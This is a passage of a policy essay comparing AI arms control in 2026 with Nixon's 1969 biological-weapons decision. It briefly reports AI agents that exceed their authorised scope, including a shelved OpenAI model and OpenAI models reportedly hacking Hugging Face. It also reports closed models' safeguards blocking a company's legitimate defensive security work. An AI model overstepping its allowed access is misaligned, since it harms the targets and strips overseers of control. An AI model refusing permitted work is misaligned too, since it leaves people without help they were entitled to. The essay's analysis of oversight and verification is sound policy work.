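Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration that day, repeating that nuclear war must never be fought. They could have added a sentence about human control of nuclear launch, but the list of the declaration's points in Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) does not include AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, so such a sentence would not have bound them.

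The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to keep. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work in practice. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That is believable for nuclear launch, but much less so for ordinary battles, where the side that decides faster may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to gain that advantage. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

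Even a narrow promise about nuclear launch could mean little if the people making the decision depend on AI. Liao warned that commanders under wartime pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions belong to people. A President with ten minutes to decide and only an AI system's warning as information would have formal control but little basis for doubting the warning. The 2024 statement covers the decision to fire but leaves open how much AI a government may use to inform it.

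### Agents that exceed their scope

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's models had already shown this danger that summer by hacking the AI company Hugging Face.

Like Nixon, OpenAI did not make its decision depend on what competitors did. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that the company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that this undercut the industry's usual claim that it cannot leave the race. But OpenAI held back one product rather than giving up agents, and it has a strong commercial reason to fix the fault and try again.

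Poor control alone is therefore usually a reason for delay. The August 1969 halt to replenishing biological stocks was also only a delay at first, and it became permanent because the review found little use for the weapons. A similar review of AI agents would find many uses, so the pressure to resume would grow as failures of control became rarer.

The delay could still be long, because it is hard to prove that a developer has fixed such a fault. Suppose a company wants to be 95 per cent confident that an agent exceeds its scope in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Under a standard statistical rule, if n independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. The company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, it could still exceed its scope up to 100 times daily. The calculation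 also assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the agent behaves the same way in both, which nobody can guarantee.

Poor control over AI agents can justify lasting restraint where a single failure would be irreversible, as with nuclear launch. A 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorised action is a nuisance when an agent issues refunds but intolerable when it could launch a missile. A lasting rule would therefore be easier to defend if it restricted where agents may act, for example by keeping them out of weapons controls, while letting developers improve them for other work.

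Governments do not always give up weapons they control badly. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia. It caused billions of dollars in damage, yet Russia continued its cyber operations. A government may tolerate an AI agent that causes damage beyond its target if it expects most of the harm to fall on others.

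### The strongest cyber tools

Earlier in September 2026, OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, a model it had classified as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the American government had already pressed another developer, Anthropic, to go further and disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

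A developer that restricts access keeps the capability and can share it with its own government, so it renounces nothing. Meselson's argument about weaker states fits this case better than any of the others. A large intelligence service already employs skilled hackers, so a public tool adds relatively little to what it can do. A criminal gang or a small state without them would gain much more.

But the same tools are useful to honest people. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team used an open Chinese model instead. This problem had little parallel in 1969, when doctors could make vaccines without bomblets. Restriction by American companies alone also has limited effect, because the people it is meant to stop can use open models too.

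Restriction is therefore most useful for gaining time. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the leading ones by about four months. If defenders need three months to repair the flaws a new model finds, they will finish before similar tools are freely available. If repairs take a year, attackers will have about eight months to exploit the flaws with those tools. Governments could make restriction more useful by helping hospitals and power companies update their systems sooner.

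Weaker states may also see such limits as an attempt to keep them weak. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Poor countries had less reason to complain about Nixon's decision, because the United States gave up the weapons itself. In the cyber case, the United States would be asking others to go without something it kept.

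### Frontier development as a whole

Frontier AI meets almost none of the conditions. At a press conference after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". He told another reporter that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump apparently believes both statements, and believing either one gives a President good reason to refuse to stop.

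Some people in politics and industry want a different course. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems 1,000 times smarter than they are. Opponents of frontier AI can argue that it is dangerous, but not that it has little value. PSAC's scientists could make both arguments about biological weapons, so a general who dismissed the talk of epidemics might still agree that the weapons were redundant.

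Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested to the Security Council a more gradual approach that would start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. The first step satisfies most of the conditions of 1969, since states have already renounced the weapons. It would do little to prepare for the later steps, because giving up something unattractive gives governments no practice in trusting each other over something valuable. In 1972 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, but a treaty took more than 20 years.

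### Who could do the science advisers' work?

The outside scientists on the PSAC panel could read secret material and reach Kissinger through DuBridge, and they had to persuade only their own government. Experts assessing AI for a promise about nuclear launch would be in the same position, because a state can sensibly keep that promise even if its rivals don't make one. Experts assessing AI for limits on frontier development would have to convince the rival state as well.

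Government institutes are the most obvious candidates. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. They can also use intelligence that outsiders never see. But their access to the models depends on the companies' goodwill, and the American centre is not very independent of the competition with China. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026. When the centre published an unfavourable evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof of American dominance. The tests may have been sound, but a Chinese official would have little reason to trust the centre's next report.

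Outside evaluators working inside the companies would have better access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accept such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators could see tests that a company would not publish, and perhaps warn of a fault before release. Their independence would depend especially on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish without permission.

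However, embedded evaluators can measure whether a model breaks into a network, while PSAC's panel judged what a weapon would add to the forces the country already had. A government cannot decide whether it can do without a model just from knowing that the model is dangerous. To make the panel's kind of judgement about AI, evaluators would need to know about military plans, existing cyber weapons and the rival's defences, none of which an AI company can show them.

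The US-China dialogue could reach the rival directly. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, and China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

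In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is the best sign that the dialogue might one day produce shared assessments. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

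For now the dialogue is a negotiation between governments, led by officials who also handle trade. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, holds the post closest to DuBridge's and has insisted that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". Each side suspects the other's motives. Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous and says the American lead is the best defence against them. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

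Shared tests could slightly reduce distrust between the United States and China. American evaluators can already download open Chinese models and check claims about them, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with closed American models. If the two governments agreed on a test and both ran it on the same open model, they could find out whether they measure danger the same way, though they would learn nothing about secret military systems.

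The United Nations group of 1969, in which Western and Soviet experts agreed on every conclusion, is a better precedent for an assessor that both sides might believe. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI. Such a panel could probably establish that poorly controlled agents are dangerous to everyone. Establishing how much an AI capability is worth to a particular army would be much harder, and the 1969 group did not attempt that for biological weapons. Trump has told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so the panel's findings might have little influence on the US government.

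### What would make cheating tolerable?

Nuclear deterrence made Soviet cheating on biological weapons tolerable because deterrence did not depend on Soviet honesty. It would still discourage a rival from using AI to launch an attack that threatened a country's survival, at least while missiles and submarines remained hard to find. But it would not deter a rival from cheating on an AI agreement to steal secrets, win markets or slowly build a stronger army, because no President could credibly threaten nuclear war over any of those.

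For frontier development, the outcome would depend largely on time. Suppose two equal rivals stop, and one secretly starts again at its old pace. By the time the honest state has found out and restarted its own work, the cheat's lead in months is

lead = D + R

where D is the time before discovery and R is the time needed to restart. If discovery takes six months and restarting takes one, the lead is seven months. The honest state can tolerate this if a rival would need, say, a two-year lead to do it lasting harm, but not if three months would be enough. The formula understates the danger if the cheat's AI systems speed up its research.

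American officials in 1969 believed that no Soviet lead in biological weapons would last long enough to matter. This was fortunate, because the scale of the Soviet programme stayed hidden for 14 years after the Convention came into force. An AI agreement would be unlikely to survive if violations went undetected for that long. They might be discovered sooner, though, because training the largest models requires data centres that satellites can see. Satellites cannot show what the computers inside are doing, so governments would still need inspectors, informants or records of chip sales.

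A shelved AI model could also be brought back much faster than a biological arsenal could be rebuilt, because the company would still have the file and could return the model to service within weeks if a rival cheated. That makes it less risky for a state to hold back a finished model, but it gives the rival less reason to believe that the state has given anything up.
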